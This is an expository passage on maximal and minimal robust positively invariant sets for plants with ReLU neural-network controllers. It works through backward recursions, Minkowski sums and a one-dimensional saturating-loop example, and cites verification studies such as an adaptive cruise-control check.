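# Maximal and minimal robust positively invariant sets for plants with neural controllers

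## Neural control loops and the sets they never leave

A robust positively invariant set is a set of states that a control loop never leaves once inside, whatever disturbances within known bounds act on it. Engineers use such sets to prove that a system will always stay safe. The theory for linear systems is old and well developed. *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems* (Kolmanovsky and Gilbert, 1998) united and extended scattered earlier results. Loops with a neural network as the controller are harder to analyze because the network can change the slope of the dynamics in thousands of places. In both cases, the two most important invariant sets are the largest one that fits inside the safety limits and the smallest one, in which trajectories settle.

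The plant is the thing under control, such as a vehicle or a reactor. Its state x is a list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) from which, together with the control input, one can predict what comes next. Time runs in steps. At each step the controller reads x and returns an input u, and the plant moves to

x+ = g(x, u) + w

where x+ is the next state and w is a disturbance. Nobody knows w in advance. The analyst knows only a bounded set W, the disturbance set, from which w comes at every step. A second set X, the constraint set, holds the states that count as safe. The controller is a neural network π whose training is over and whose weights no longer change. Putting u = π(x) into the plant, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, leaves a rule in the state alone, the closed loop:

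x+ = f(x) + w, with f(x) = g(x, π(x)).

Besides wind and friction, W can represent the error a neural network makes when it imitates another controller. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021), the network imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. If the worst error stays below a threshold, an invariant set guarantees that the loop with the network still meets its constraints. The reason for imitating the controller is speed. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) notes that a network takes very little computation to evaluate in real time, though training it beforehand may take a lot, and that neural controllers often work well in practice but generally lack a certificate of stability.

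### Why finitely many steps do not settle it

Most automated tools for neural loops check behavior over only a finite number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes this number, T, in its definition of a neural feedback system. Starting from a set of initial states, a tool computes the states the loop can reach at each step up to T and checks whether any of them are unsafe at that step. If none are, the loop is proven safe through step T, but it could still reach an unsafe state later.

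Raising T has limited benefit. A verifier usually encloses each reachable set in a simple shape, such as a box, and starts the next step from that shape, so the over-approximation error accumulates. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, says this is why such tools cannot reach an unbounded horizon, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) adds that their performance degrades rapidly as the horizon grows. Exact computation avoids this error, but the network to be analyzed still grows with T. As Vincent and Schwager (2022) note in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, applying a network T times in a row is the same as applying one network made of T copies in sequence.

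An invariant set lets us check a single step instead of a long trajectory. Suppose that every state in a set S is safe and that every possible successor of a state in S is also in S. Then, by induction, a trajectory that starts in S never leaves it and is always safe. Computer scientists call this the method of inductive invariants. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) lists its three conditions: the invariant holds at all initial states, every transition preserves it, and it implies safety.

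*Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a system can meet its constraints for all time if and only if its initial state lies in an invariant set. Searching only for invariant sets therefore excludes no case in which the system is safe. The "only if" direction is less obvious, but it has a short proof for a loop with a fixed controller. If the loop stays safe for ever from some state, then that state and every state the loop can reach from it are safe. The successors of these states are also reachable, so together the states form an invariant set.

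The one-step check still includes the neural network, which can make it slow. When Zhou and Tripakis gave a solver the whole condition at once, it timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Splitting the condition into a part about the controller and a part about its environment let them complete the check in seconds for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons.

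Finding a candidate set to check is a separate difficulty. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished controller from a vendor and may not alter it. Their verifier accepts only boxes as input sets, but the invariant sets of a strongly nonlinear loop are rarely boxes. So they train a second, invertible network that deforms the state space until a chosen box appears invariant, prove that it is, and map it back to a curved set in the original space. This method found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a baseline adapted from earlier work found none.

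### The definition, and two operations on sets

Write f(S) for the set of all f(x) with x in S. A set S is robust positively invariant, or RPI for short, if

f(S) + W ⊆ S ⊆ X.

The left inclusion keeps the loop's state in S, and the right one makes S safe. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) uses the same chain for linear models whose matrix may change from step to step. When there is no disturbance (W = {0}), S is called positively invariant.

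The plus sign between two sets denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each. For intervals the endpoints add, so [−0.5, 0.5] + [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.7, 0.7]. Its counterpart, the Pontryagin difference S ⊖ W, is the set of points that stay in S after any element of W is added. For example, [−1, 1] ⊖ [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.8, 0.8]. The point 0.9 is excluded because adding 0.2 gives 1.1, which is outside [−1, 1]. If W is wider than S, the difference is empty.

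All of f(x) + W lies in S exactly when f(x) lies in S ⊖ W, so the left half of the definition is equivalent to f(S) ⊆ S ⊖ W. Once we shrink the target from S to S ⊖ W, we can check the condition without considering w.

However, the two operations do not always undo each other. Let S be the union of [0, 1] and [3, 3.1]. Subtracting W = [−0.2, 0.2] leaves [0.2, 0.8], and adding W back gives only [0, 1], so the piece [3, 3.1] is lost. This cannot happen when S is a single interval at least as wide as W, but it can when S has several pieces, and neural loops produce such sets.

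### ReLU controllers make piecewise affine loops

Most of the exact results for neural loops assume a ReLU network. Such a network alternates affine maps (a matrix times the input, plus a constant vector) with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each entry.

Each neuron is therefore either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. The activation pattern records which neurons are on. When the pattern is fixed, the network is a chain of affine maps, which is itself an affine map. A first-layer neuron is on when an affine function of the network input x is positive, which defines a half-space. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the same holds for the second layer, and so on down the network. The inputs that share a pattern thus form an intersection of half-spaces, which is a polyhedron. On a boundary between two polyhedra, some neuron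 has input zero and outputs zero whether it is counted as on or off, so the affine pieces agree there.

A ReLU network is a continuous piecewise affine (PWA) function, which means it is affine on each of finitely many polyhedral regions and continuous across their boundaries. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also proves the converse, that every continuous PWA function can be represented exactly by some ReLU network.

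What is practical depends on the number of regions. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but no input can produce most of them. Vincent and Schwager describe a random network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons that has 166 regions, compared with about a million conceivable patterns. Their rule of thumb is that a network with n inputs has about N^n regions. Even so, a few hundred neurons can produce between 100,000 and a million regions.

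Now close the loop around an affine plant, x+ = Ax + Bu + c + w. On a region where the network equals u = Kx + d, substitution gives

x+ = (A + BK)x + Bd + c + w

which is again affine. A PWA plant only cuts the regions further. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) studies loops of this kind. With a curved plant, or with a smooth activation function such as tanh, the exact piecewise description is lost and one has to work with bounds.

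### The saturating loop

The smallest interesting example has one state and two neurons. The plant is

x+ = 1.5x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

Left alone it is unstable, since each step multiplies the state by 1.5. The controller is the network

u = −(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1).

The controller's first neuron is on when x > −1, and its second is on when x > 1. The second neuron therefore cannot be on while the first is off, so only three of the four on/off patterns can occur. They correspond to the regions x ≤ −1, −1 < x ≤ 1 and x > 1.

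| Region | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | Input u | Closed loop x+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5x + 1 + w |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 0 | −x | 0.5x + w |
| x ≥ 1 | x + 1 | x − 1 | −1 | 1.5x − 1 + w |

The network computes u = −sat(x), where sat clips its argument to the interval from −1 to 1, and the closed loop is x+ = 1.5x − sat(x) + w. The network uses two neurons to represent the three linear pieces of sat. This agrees with a corollary in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), which states that a function of one variable with p linear pieces needs only p − 1 neurons if its first or last piece is flat.

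The controller opposes the state with a force proportional to it, capped at one unit. Near zero, the loop halves the state at each step. Beyond ±1, the force stays at its cap while the plant's own growth keeps increasing with the state. Without disturbance, the two balance exactly at x = 2, and above 2 the state grows without bound.

Suppose for now that a state is safe if |x| ≤ 2, and consider S = [−1, 1]. The middle piece sends S to [−0.5, 0.5], and adding W gives [−0.7, 0.7], which lies in S. So S is RPI, and every trajectory that starts in S stays safe forever.

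In the same loop, for any horizon T, some starting points slightly above 1.6 pass a T-step check but can still leave the safe set later. With the disturbance held at 0.2, the right-hand piece becomes x+ = 1.5x − 0.8. This map has a fixed point at 1.6 and multiplies every other state's distance from it by 1.5. A trajectory from 1.61 reaches only 1.984 after nine steps and passes 2 at the tenth. Since f is increasing, no other disturbance sequence pushes the state higher, and none takes it below −0.4. An exact verifier with T = 9 would therefore pass 1.61, which is correct for those nine steps. From 1.6001, the trajectory leaves the safe set at step 21.

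### Controlled invariance and regions of attraction

An RPI set is easy to confuse with a controlled invariant set, in which the input can be chosen freely instead of being set by a fixed controller. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, define the latter for a plant without disturbance as a set in which every state has some admissible input that keeps the next state in the set. With disturbances, that same input must keep the next state in the set for every disturbance w. The neural network in their title is part of the plant model, where it corrects the textbook equations, and is not the controller.

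For the plant of the saturating loop, with any input |u| ≤ 1 allowed, the set [−0.2, 0.2] is controlled invariant because u = −1.5x cancels the state and leaves x+ = w, which is in the set. The set is not RPI under the network, which applies u = −x, because the successors then fill [−0.3, 0.3]. Raković and Mayne (2005) explain in *Set Robust Control Invariance for Linear Discrete Time Systems* that a robust control invariant set becomes RPI once one fixes a control law that gives a suitable input at each state.

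*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) presents it as an advantage that control invariant sets do not depend on any one control law. This is an advantage for a controller that re-optimises its input at every step. But control invariance guarantees only that some controller could keep the state in the set, which is the wrong guarantee for a network that a vendor has already delivered. The largest control invariant set still gives an outer bound. If the network issues only admissible inputs, each of its RPI sets is also control invariant and therefore lies inside the largest one.

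An equilibrium's region of attraction is the set of states from which trajectories converge to it. The usual proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere and, in the version Li and colleagues check, lower after every step.

Keeping the state inside a set does not guarantee that it converges to zero. Without disturbance, the saturating loop keeps [−2, 2] invariant, but the endpoints are fixed points and only the states strictly between them converge to zero. A loop that does converge can still be unsafe. The loop x+ = −0.9x brings every state to zero, but if the safe set is −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, the state 1 leaves it at the first step by moving to −0.9.

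Under a persistent disturbance, the state cannot in general converge to a point, so the target has to be a set. In the saturating loop, for example, the state 0 moves to w. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) work in continuous time and call an invariant set attracting if every trajectory from a surrounding region eventually enters and stays in any neighbourhood of the set, however small. Raković and Mayne impose the stronger requirement that the distance to the set shrink at a geometric rate.

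### Why there is a largest set, and why a smallest is harder

Let S₁ and S₂ be RPI. Any state in their union belongs to at least one of them, and all its successors stay in that set, hence in the union. The same argument holds for any collection of RPI sets, even an infinite one. The union of all RPI sets inside X is therefore RPI, and it is the maximal RPI set because it contains all the others. The argument doesn't require f to be linear, continuous or otherwise special, so it applies unchanged to neural loops. It doesn't show whether the maximal set is nonempty, since the empty set is trivially RPI, or how to compute it. The maximal set can be computed by a recursion that works backward from X.

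The intersection of two RPI sets S₁ and S₂ is also RPI, because all successors of a state in both sets remain in both. This fails in general for controlled invariant sets, since the input that keeps the state in one set may drive it out of the other. The smallest RPI set cannot always be defined as the intersection of all nonempty RPI sets, because that intersection may be empty. For example, the saturating loop without disturbance has equilibria at −2, 0 and 2, and each of these points alone is an invariant set, so the intersection of all nonempty invariant sets is empty.

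Nested nonempty invariant sets can also have an empty intersection. Under x+ = 0.5x, the interval (0, a] is invariant for every a > 0, but no point lies in all of these intervals. This cannot happen if the sets are closed (they include their boundary points) and bounded.

A minimal RPI set is therefore workably defined in local terms, as a nonempty closed RPI set with no smaller nonempty closed RPI set inside it. Such a set exists whenever the loop has a nonempty RPI set that is closed and bounded, because nested sets of that kind always share a point and their intersection is again RPI. A stable linear loop has exactly one minimal RPI set, which Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024), in *Polyhedral Control Design*, identify as the limit of the sets the loop can reach. But a neural loop can have several, even under a disturbance that never stops.

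## The largest safe invariant set and the backward recursion

The maximal RPI set is the union of all RPI sets in X, but nobody can compute it by listing them all. The backward recursion starts with X and removes the states that some disturbance can push out of X in one step. It then removes the states that some disturbance can push into the part just removed, and so on. If a step removes nothing, the remaining set is the maximal RPI set.

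### The predecessor operator

For a target set S, the robust predecessor set is

Pre(S) = {x ∈ X : f(x) + W ⊆ S}.

Pre(S) is the set of safe states whose next state lies in S whatever the disturbance. A safe state x meets this condition exactly when f(x) ∈ S ⊖ W, so computing Pre(S) means shrinking S by W and then finding every safe state that f maps into the shrunken set.

From here on, let the safe set of the saturating loop be X = [−3, 3]. Shrinking X by W leaves [−2.8, 2.8]. The right-hand piece of the loop, 1.5x − 1, reaches 2.8 at x = 3.8/1.5 ≈ 2.533. The left-hand piece is symmetric, so Pre(X) is about [−2.533, 2.533].

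In this notation, a set S is RPI exactly when S ⊆ Pre(S). Pre is also monotone, meaning that if S₁ ⊆ S₂, then Pre(S₁) ⊆ Pre(S₂), because a state that always lands in S₁ also always lands in S₂. Monotonicity is enough to apply the Knaster-Tarski theorem, by which Pre has a greatest fixed point, a set M = Pre(M) that contains every other fixed point, and M is the union of all RPI sets. Wang and Axehill use the theorem to identify the maximal RPI set with M.

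A direct argument also shows that the maximal RPI set M is the largest fixed point of Pre. Since M is RPI, M ⊆ Pre(M). Applying Pre to both sides gives Pre(M) ⊆ Pre(Pre(M)), so Pre(M) is also RPI. M contains every RPI set, so Pre(M) ⊆ M and therefore Pre(M) = M. Any other fixed point is also RPI, so it lies inside M.

Finding a set that equals its own predecessor set is not enough, because it may not be the greatest such set. In the saturating loop, [−0.4, 0.4] is also a fixed point, because shrinking it by W leaves [−0.2, 0.2], and the middle piece 0.5x sends exactly [−0.4, 0.4] onto that interval.

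### Safe for k steps

The backward recursion applies the operator again and again, starting from the constraint set:

X₀ = X, Xₖ₊₁ = Pre(Xₖ).

The idea dates back to at least 1972, when Bertsekas published a paper on keeping a system in a region indefinitely. That paper is the earliest source that Raković and Fiacchini (2008) cite for the idea in *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or “Encircling the Square”*. Wang and Axehill state the idea in general form for linear models with both a disturbance and a varying matrix.

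X₁ is the set of states that are safe now and certain to be safe after one step. X₂ is the set of safe states that are certain to be in X₁ after one step. Continuing this way, Xₖ is the set of initial states from which every trajectory stays in X at times 0 to k, which is also the set of states that an exact verifier with horizon k accepts.

The sets Xₖ shrink or stay the same as k grows, and they always contain M. X₀ contains M by definition, and if Xₖ contains M, then monotonicity gives M = Pre(M) ⊆ Pre(Xₖ) = Xₖ₊₁. To show that the intersection of all the Xₖ is no larger than M, take a state x in the intersection. For every k, x is in Xₖ₊₁, so all its successors are in Xₖ. The successors are therefore in the intersection too, so the intersection is RPI and lies inside M.

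That last step is easier for a fixed controller than for a freely chosen input. With a free input, a state might need one input to reach X₅ and a different one to reach X₆, so the proof must show that a single input works for all k.

In the saturating loop every iterate is an interval [−r, r]. Its predecessor set ends where 1.5x − 1 = r − 0.2, so each half-width r gives the next one, (r + 0.8)/1.5. Starting from 3, the half-width after k steps is

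1.6 + 1.4 · (2/3)ᵏ

and the limit is M = [−1.6, 1.6]. The recursion comes as close to M as one likes but never reaches it. Why this happens here, and which loops avoid it, is a question about contraction that needs the smallest invariant set first.

No iterate is RPI until the recursion reaches M. With w = 0.2, the state at the right end of Xₖ moves to the right end of Xₖ₋₁ and so on, reaching 3 after k steps and 3.7 one step later. The same is true of every loop, because an RPI iterate would have to lie inside M, and every iterate contains M, so the iterate would equal M and the recursion would be finished. Stopping early therefore gives a set that contains unsafe states.

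If a state is outside Xₖ, some disturbance sequence drives it out of X within k steps, and an empty Xₖ proves that no state is safe for ever. Caravani (2005), in *On the Approximation of Invariant Sets for Constrained LDT Systems*, is therefore a little harsh in calling the information in such iterates "essentially worthless" apart from the guarantee for k steps.

### Three ways to write the recursion

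Programs implement the recursion in three forms, which Wang and Axehill prove equivalent. Let Q(S) be the set of all states, safe or not, whose successors all lie in S, so that Pre(S) = Q(S) ∩ X. Let Yₖ be the set of initial states from which every trajectory is in X at time k, even if it left X earlier. Then Xₖ is the intersection of Y₀ through Yₖ.

| Form | Update | Stopping test |
|---|---|---|
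| Standard | Xₖ₊₁ = Q(Xₖ) ∩ X | Xₖ ⊆ Xₖ₊₁ |
| Self-restricted | Xₖ₊₁ = Q(Xₖ) ∩ Xₖ | Xₖ ⊆ Q(Xₖ) |
| Incremental | Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∩ Yₖ₊₁ | Xₖ ⊆ Yₖ₊₁ |

The standard and self-restricted forms agree because the iterates are nested. Every state in Xₖ₊₁ is already in Xₖ, so intersecting with Xₖ instead of X removes no more states. The incremental form agrees with them because being safe up to time k + 1 means being safe up to time k and also at time k + 1.

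Any of the tests works with any form of the recursion. The standard test compares two consecutive iterates. The test Xₖ ⊆ Q(Xₖ) checks whether Xₖ is itself RPI, and a program can run it before computing the intersection. The test Xₖ ⊆ Yₖ₊₁ checks whether the new constraint is redundant. If any of these tests succeeds at some k, then Xₖ = Xₖ₊₁ = M. M is then called finitely determined, and the first k at which Xₖ = M is its determination index.

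The tests have to be exact. Suppose a program runs the recursion on the saturating loop and stops once consecutive half-widths differ by less than 0.001. It stops at X₁₇, whose half-width is about 1.6014. This set is not invariant, because a constant disturbance of 0.2 drives the state from the set's right endpoint out of [−3, 3] at step 18.

Although the three forms produce the same sets, they handle the constraints differently, and Wang and Axehill found substantial differences in computing cost. They report that the classical work on linear loops mainly developed the incremental form. For a linear loop x+ = Ax + w it is especially convenient, because the effect of the disturbances separates from the effect of the initial state:

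Yₖ = {x : Aᵏx ∈ X ⊖ (W + AW + … + Aᵏ⁻¹W)}.

The sum in brackets is the set of all displacements that k disturbances can cause. If X is a polyhedron, each step shrinks X by one more term of the sum and adds another batch of linear inequalities in x.

### What carries over to a nonlinear loop

The definition of Pre, its monotonicity, the greatest fixed point, the meaning of Xₖ, the limit, the three forms and their stopping tests hold for any function f, and therefore for any plant with any fixed network. The formula for Yₖ does not carry over to nonlinear loops, where the state after two steps is f(f(x) + w₀) + w₁ and the effect of w₀ depends on the initial state x.

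Raković and Villanueva (2017), in *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set*, run the recursion on polynomial loops without disturbance. If polynomial inequalities define X, substituting f into them gives the inequalities for the next step, so every iterate is also defined by polynomial inequalities. Their number grows only linearly with k, but their degree grows exponentially. Raković and Villanueva avoid this growth by describing Xₖ through repeated application of f, without expanding the compositions. The recursion is finished when the minimum of each new constraint function over Xₖ is nonnegative.

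The choice is similar for a neural loop. The incremental form always uses the simple set X as its target but applies the network k times in a row. The standard form applies the network only once per step, but its target Xₖ becomes increasingly complicated. For ReLU controllers, one can compute each predecessor set exactly, region by region.

As in the linear case, M is closed if X is closed and f is continuous, which covers ReLU controllers on continuous plants. For linear models, Wang and Axehill also prove that M is convex whenever X is, but with a neural controller, a single neuron can make M nonconvex. An example is the plant x+ = 3x + u on X = [0, 1], without disturbance, with the controller u = −6 ReLU(x − 0.5). The closed loop is 3x on the left half of X and 3 − 3x on the right half. States between 1/3 and 2/3 leave X in one step, so X₁ consists of [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1]. Each later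 step removes the open middle third of every remaining interval, so Xₖ consists of 2ᵏ intervals, and M is the Cantor set, which contains no interval of positive length.

Wang and Axehill show that for linear models, multiplying both X and W by some factor multiplies M by the same factor. This property also fails for the saturating loop. Multiplying by ten gives X = [−30, 30] and |w| ≤ 2, but the controller can still apply only one unit of force. A constant disturbance of 2 directed away from zero then drives every state out of X, so M is empty instead of [−16, 16]. Results from one operating range therefore do not carry over to a larger one, even if the disturbances grow in proportion.

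### Working outward from a small safe set

When the same recursion starts from a small RPI set Z₀, the iterates grow instead of shrinking, because Z₀ ⊆ Pre(Z₀) and Pre is monotone. Each iterate satisfies Zₖ ⊆ Pre(Zₖ), so each is RPI, and all of them lie inside M. For loops whose input is free, Caravani calls this the internal algorithm and the version that starts from X the external algorithm.

For the saturating loop, [−0.5, 0.5] is a suitable seed, because its successors fill only [−0.45, 0.45]. The half-widths from the two starting points are:

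| Step k | Inward from X | Outward from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.533 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.222 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.015 | 1.067 |
| 4 | 1.877 | 1.244 |
| 5 | 1.784 | 1.363 |
| 10 | 1.624 | 1.569 |

Both columns tend to 1.6, but the outward recursion can be stopped at any row and still give a valid certificate. After ten steps, every state with |x| ≤ 1.569 is proven safe forever. Running both recursions also bounds the error, leaving only the states with |x| between 1.569 and 1.624 undecided.

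Raković and Fiacchini use a stable linear loop in two dimensions to show that the outward recursion does not reach the largest safe invariant set from every seed. The first state variable halves at each step and receives a disturbance between −1 and 1. The second shrinks by a fixed factor and receives no disturbance. If neither variable may exceed 3 in magnitude, the whole square is invariant. But the line segment on which the second variable is zero is also a fixed point of Pre, so a recursion that starts there never leaves it. A seed of nonzero width can also fail in the one-dimensional saturating loop, where the recursion makes no progress from [−0.4, 0.4] but reaches the limit from [−0.5, 0.5].

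Raković and Fiacchini rule this out in linear loops by requiring a seed S whose successors lie in θS for some θ < 1, so the loop strictly contracts S. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] meets this condition with θ = 0.9, but [−0.4, 0.4] fails it because it would need θ = 1. Before starting the outward recursion, they enlarge S by the largest factor γ for which γS fits inside X. If the smallest invariant set lies strictly inside X, as they assume, the recursion from γS reaches M in finitely many steps.

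They also give a variant that needs less computation, which intersects the kth outer iterate with θ⁻ᵏγS. The intersection is RPI at every step, although neither set alone need be both RPI and contained in X. When S is an ellipsoid and X a polytope, this avoids shrinking curved sets by W, which is computationally demanding. The distance between the intersection and M is at most a constant times γ′ − θ⁻ᵏγ, where γ′ is the smallest factor for which γ′S contains X, and it is zero once θ⁻ᵏγ ≥ γ′.

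Enlarging a seed in this way relies on linearity. In the saturating loop, for example, stretching [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1.7, 1.7] produces a set that is not RPI, even though it lies well inside X. The plain outward recursion also applies to neural loops, and stopping early is still safe, but the iterates may converge to a set much smaller than M.

The two-equilibrium loop, x+ = 0.5x + sat(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, shows how much can be missing. Without disturbance it has stable equilibria at −2 and 2 and an unstable one at 0. With X = [−3, 3], all of X is RPI, because even from 3 the next state is at most 2.6, so M = X. From the seed [1.5, 2.5], the recursion gives [1.2, 2.8], then about [0.867, 3], and the left end then approaches 0.2 without reaching it. More than half of M is missing, because the recursion adds only states that every disturbance sequence brings into the seed, and states below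 −0.2 settle around −2 instead. Adding the mirror-image seed [−2.5, −1.5] recovers these, but not the states from −0.2 to 0.2, which are safe but where the disturbance can hold the loop forever, so that it never reaches either seed.

The user also has to supply the seed. An equilibrium is enough if there is no disturbance. For linear systems with a disturbance and a free input, Caravani knew of no general procedure and proposed one that first finds an invariant set for an enlarged constraint set and then scales it down, which again uses linearity. If a ReLU loop has an equilibrium inside one affine region and is stable there, the loop is linear near that equilibrium, and linear theory gives an RPI set around it. This set works as a seed if the disturbances are small enough for it to fit inside the region. The seed [−0.5, 0.5] is of this type.

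### How much of the safe set a controller keeps

A small M can mean a poor controller or a difficult plant. Comparing M with the plant's maximal controlled invariant set helps distinguish the two cases, because that set contains M for every controller that uses only admissible inputs. It is computed by the same recursion, except that a state is kept if some admissible input brings it into the target for every disturbance.

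In the saturating loop's plant, some input with |u| ≤ 1 moves the state x into [−r, r] whatever the disturbance if 1.5|x| − 1 ≤ r − 0.2. The recursion gives the same half-widths as before and again converges to [−1.6, 1.6]. The network therefore keeps safe every state that any controller within this input bound could keep safe, so retraining cannot enlarge M.

A weaker controller, u = −0.8 sat(x), gives a smaller maximal RPI set. With the disturbance at 0.2, the right-hand piece of the closed-loop map is 1.5x − 0.6, whose fixed point is 1.2, so the set is only [−1.2, 1.2]. This controller excludes the states with |x| between 1.2 and 1.6, in addition to those beyond 1.6, which are excluded because of the plant.

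Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, compute a controlled invariant set S for the plant once and use it to test finished driving software. For each controller, they check whether every successor of every state in S is also in S. If so, S is RPI under that controller.

One of the controllers Nenchev and colleagues checked is a ReLU network for adaptive cruise control, with 30 hidden neurons and 151 parameters. The state consists of the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle in front and the gap between them. The disturbance is the acceleration of the vehicle in front, which ranges from −2 to 1 m/s². The gap must stay above both 5 metres and the distance the car travels in 0.8 seconds. A general-purpose program checker timed out on the network after an hour. When they checked the surrounding code and the network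 separately, they found a counterexample in 21.4 minutes, including one minute for the neural network verifier.

In the counterexample, the vehicle in front brakes while the gap is too short. The network brakes almost as hard as it can, but this is not enough. Keeping the state inside a maximal controlled invariant set is hard for any controller at the set's edge. At x = 1.6 in the saturating loop, for example, only u = −1 keeps the state in the set, and even u = −0.99 fails. Of the seven controllers tested, only the two model predictive ones passed, one for cruise control and one for lane keeping. Two simpler, non-neural lane-keeping controllers failed within five minutes.

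If S is exactly the maximal controlled invariant set, the check is complete because a state whose successor leaves S cannot belong to M, which means some disturbance sequence eventually makes the loop unsafe from that state. If S is only an inner approximation, a state that fails the check may still be safe. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* replaces the safe set with a box inside it before computing its sets for a lane-keeping vehicle. Such sets can certify safety, but they give no upper bound on the largest invariant set in the original safe set.

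Even an exact check gives only a yes or no answer for the whole of S. The controller −0.8 sat(x) fails the check on [−1.6, 1.6], although it is safe forever on [−1.2, 1.2]. Only states with |x| above about 1.467 leave [−1.6, 1.6] in one step, but states with |x| between 1.2 and 1.467 can still leave later, even though they pass the one-step check. Finding the part of S that this controller does keep safe requires running the backward recursion with the controller in the loop.

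The upper bound also changes with the hardware. Nenchev (2025), in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, asks whether the same cruise-control software is safe on three vehicle configurations that differ in braking response, sensor range, computing cycle and actuation delay. Each step of delay adds a state variable, because the model must store commands that have not yet taken effect. The configuration with a 0.1-second cycle has a larger controlled invariant set than the two with 0.2-second cycles, mainly because it can react sooner. Nenchev limits the recursion to 100 iterations. If it stopped there before converging, the resulting set might not be controlled invariant, and a controller could fail the one-step check at a state that no controller could keep safe. A pass would still be valid, because the check itself proves that the set is invariant under the controller.

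## The smallest invariant set of a linear loop

The maximal RPI set depends on the constraint set X. The minimal one depends only on how the loop accumulates disturbances, so for now we can leave X aside and call a set S RPI if f(S) + W ⊆ S. Take the linear loop x+ = Ax + w, start it at the origin and let k disturbances act on it. The states it can reach after k steps form the set

Rₖ = W + AW + A²W + … + Aᵏ⁻¹W.

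The latest disturbance enters the state unchanged, the one before it has been multiplied by A once, and so on back to the first. The sets therefore satisfy Rₖ₊₁ = ARₖ + W, with R₀ = {0}. The incremental form of the backward recursion subtracts the same Rₖ from X.

Let W be closed and bounded and contain the origin, and let A be stable, which means that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The powers of A then shrink to zero at a geometric rate, so the sizes of the terms have a finite total and the sets Rₖ converge to

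R∞ = W + AW + A²W + …

Between −1 and 1 the saturating loop is linear, x+ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.2. The terms of the sum have half-widths 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which add up to 0.4, so R∞ = [−0.4, 0.4]. This is the starting interval that the outward recursion did not enlarge.

### Why the sum is the minimal set

Multiplying the series by A and adding W gives the same series back, so AR∞ + W = R∞ and R∞ is RPI.

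R∞ lies inside every other nonempty closed RPI set S. To see this, let x be any state in S. After k steps the loop is at Aᵏx + r, and we can choose the disturbances to make r any point of Rₖ. All these states are in S because S is RPI. As k grows, Aᵏx goes to zero, so S contains points arbitrarily close to every point of R∞. Since S is closed, it contains R∞.

Without the requirement that the set be closed, R∞ would not be the smallest RPI set of the scalar loop, because the open interval (−0.4, 0.4) is also RPI and slightly smaller. This interval consists of the states that the loop can reach from zero in finitely many steps, and the loop approaches the endpoints ±0.4 only in the limit.

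Wang and Axehill prove the same result without assuming that W is closed or contains the origin, so the sets Rₖ may not be nested. For x+ = 0.5x + 1, where the disturbance always equals 1, the Rₖ are the single points 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The minimal set is {2}, which contains none of them. Wang and Axehill therefore define the limit as the set of points that the Rₖ come arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

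As Houska and colleagues note, the reachable sets converge to the same limit from any bounded set of initial states. If the initial set S is RPI, they also shrink toward the limit, because AS + W lies inside S and is again RPI. In the scalar loop, starting from [−1, 1] gives intervals with half-widths 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475, each of which is RPI. The recursion can therefore stop at any step and still give an RPI set, provided it starts from one.

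If X is closed, the maximal RPI set M is nonempty exactly when R∞ ⊆ X, so the minimal set also determines whether a safe invariant set exists. In *On Maximal Robustly Positively Invariant Sets*, Nguyen, Olaru and Stoican credit this criterion to Kolmanovsky and Gilbert. If R∞ lies in X, it is itself a safe invariant set, so M is nonempty. Conversely, M is closed because X is, so if M is nonempty it must contain R∞. An outer approximation of R∞ that fits inside X is enough to confirm that R∞ ⊆ X.

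Controllers also use the set. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, gives the example of tube-based model predictive control, which tightens its constraints by the size of an RPI set to leave room for disturbances. A smaller set therefore restricts the controller less.

### Why the sum almost never ends

The width of a Minkowski sum in any direction is the sum of the widths of its parts, so adding AᵏW to Rₖ makes the set strictly wider in any direction where AᵏW has positive width. The sum therefore ends only if AᵏW = {0} for some k. When W has nonempty interior, this requires Aᵏ = 0, which means A is nilpotent.

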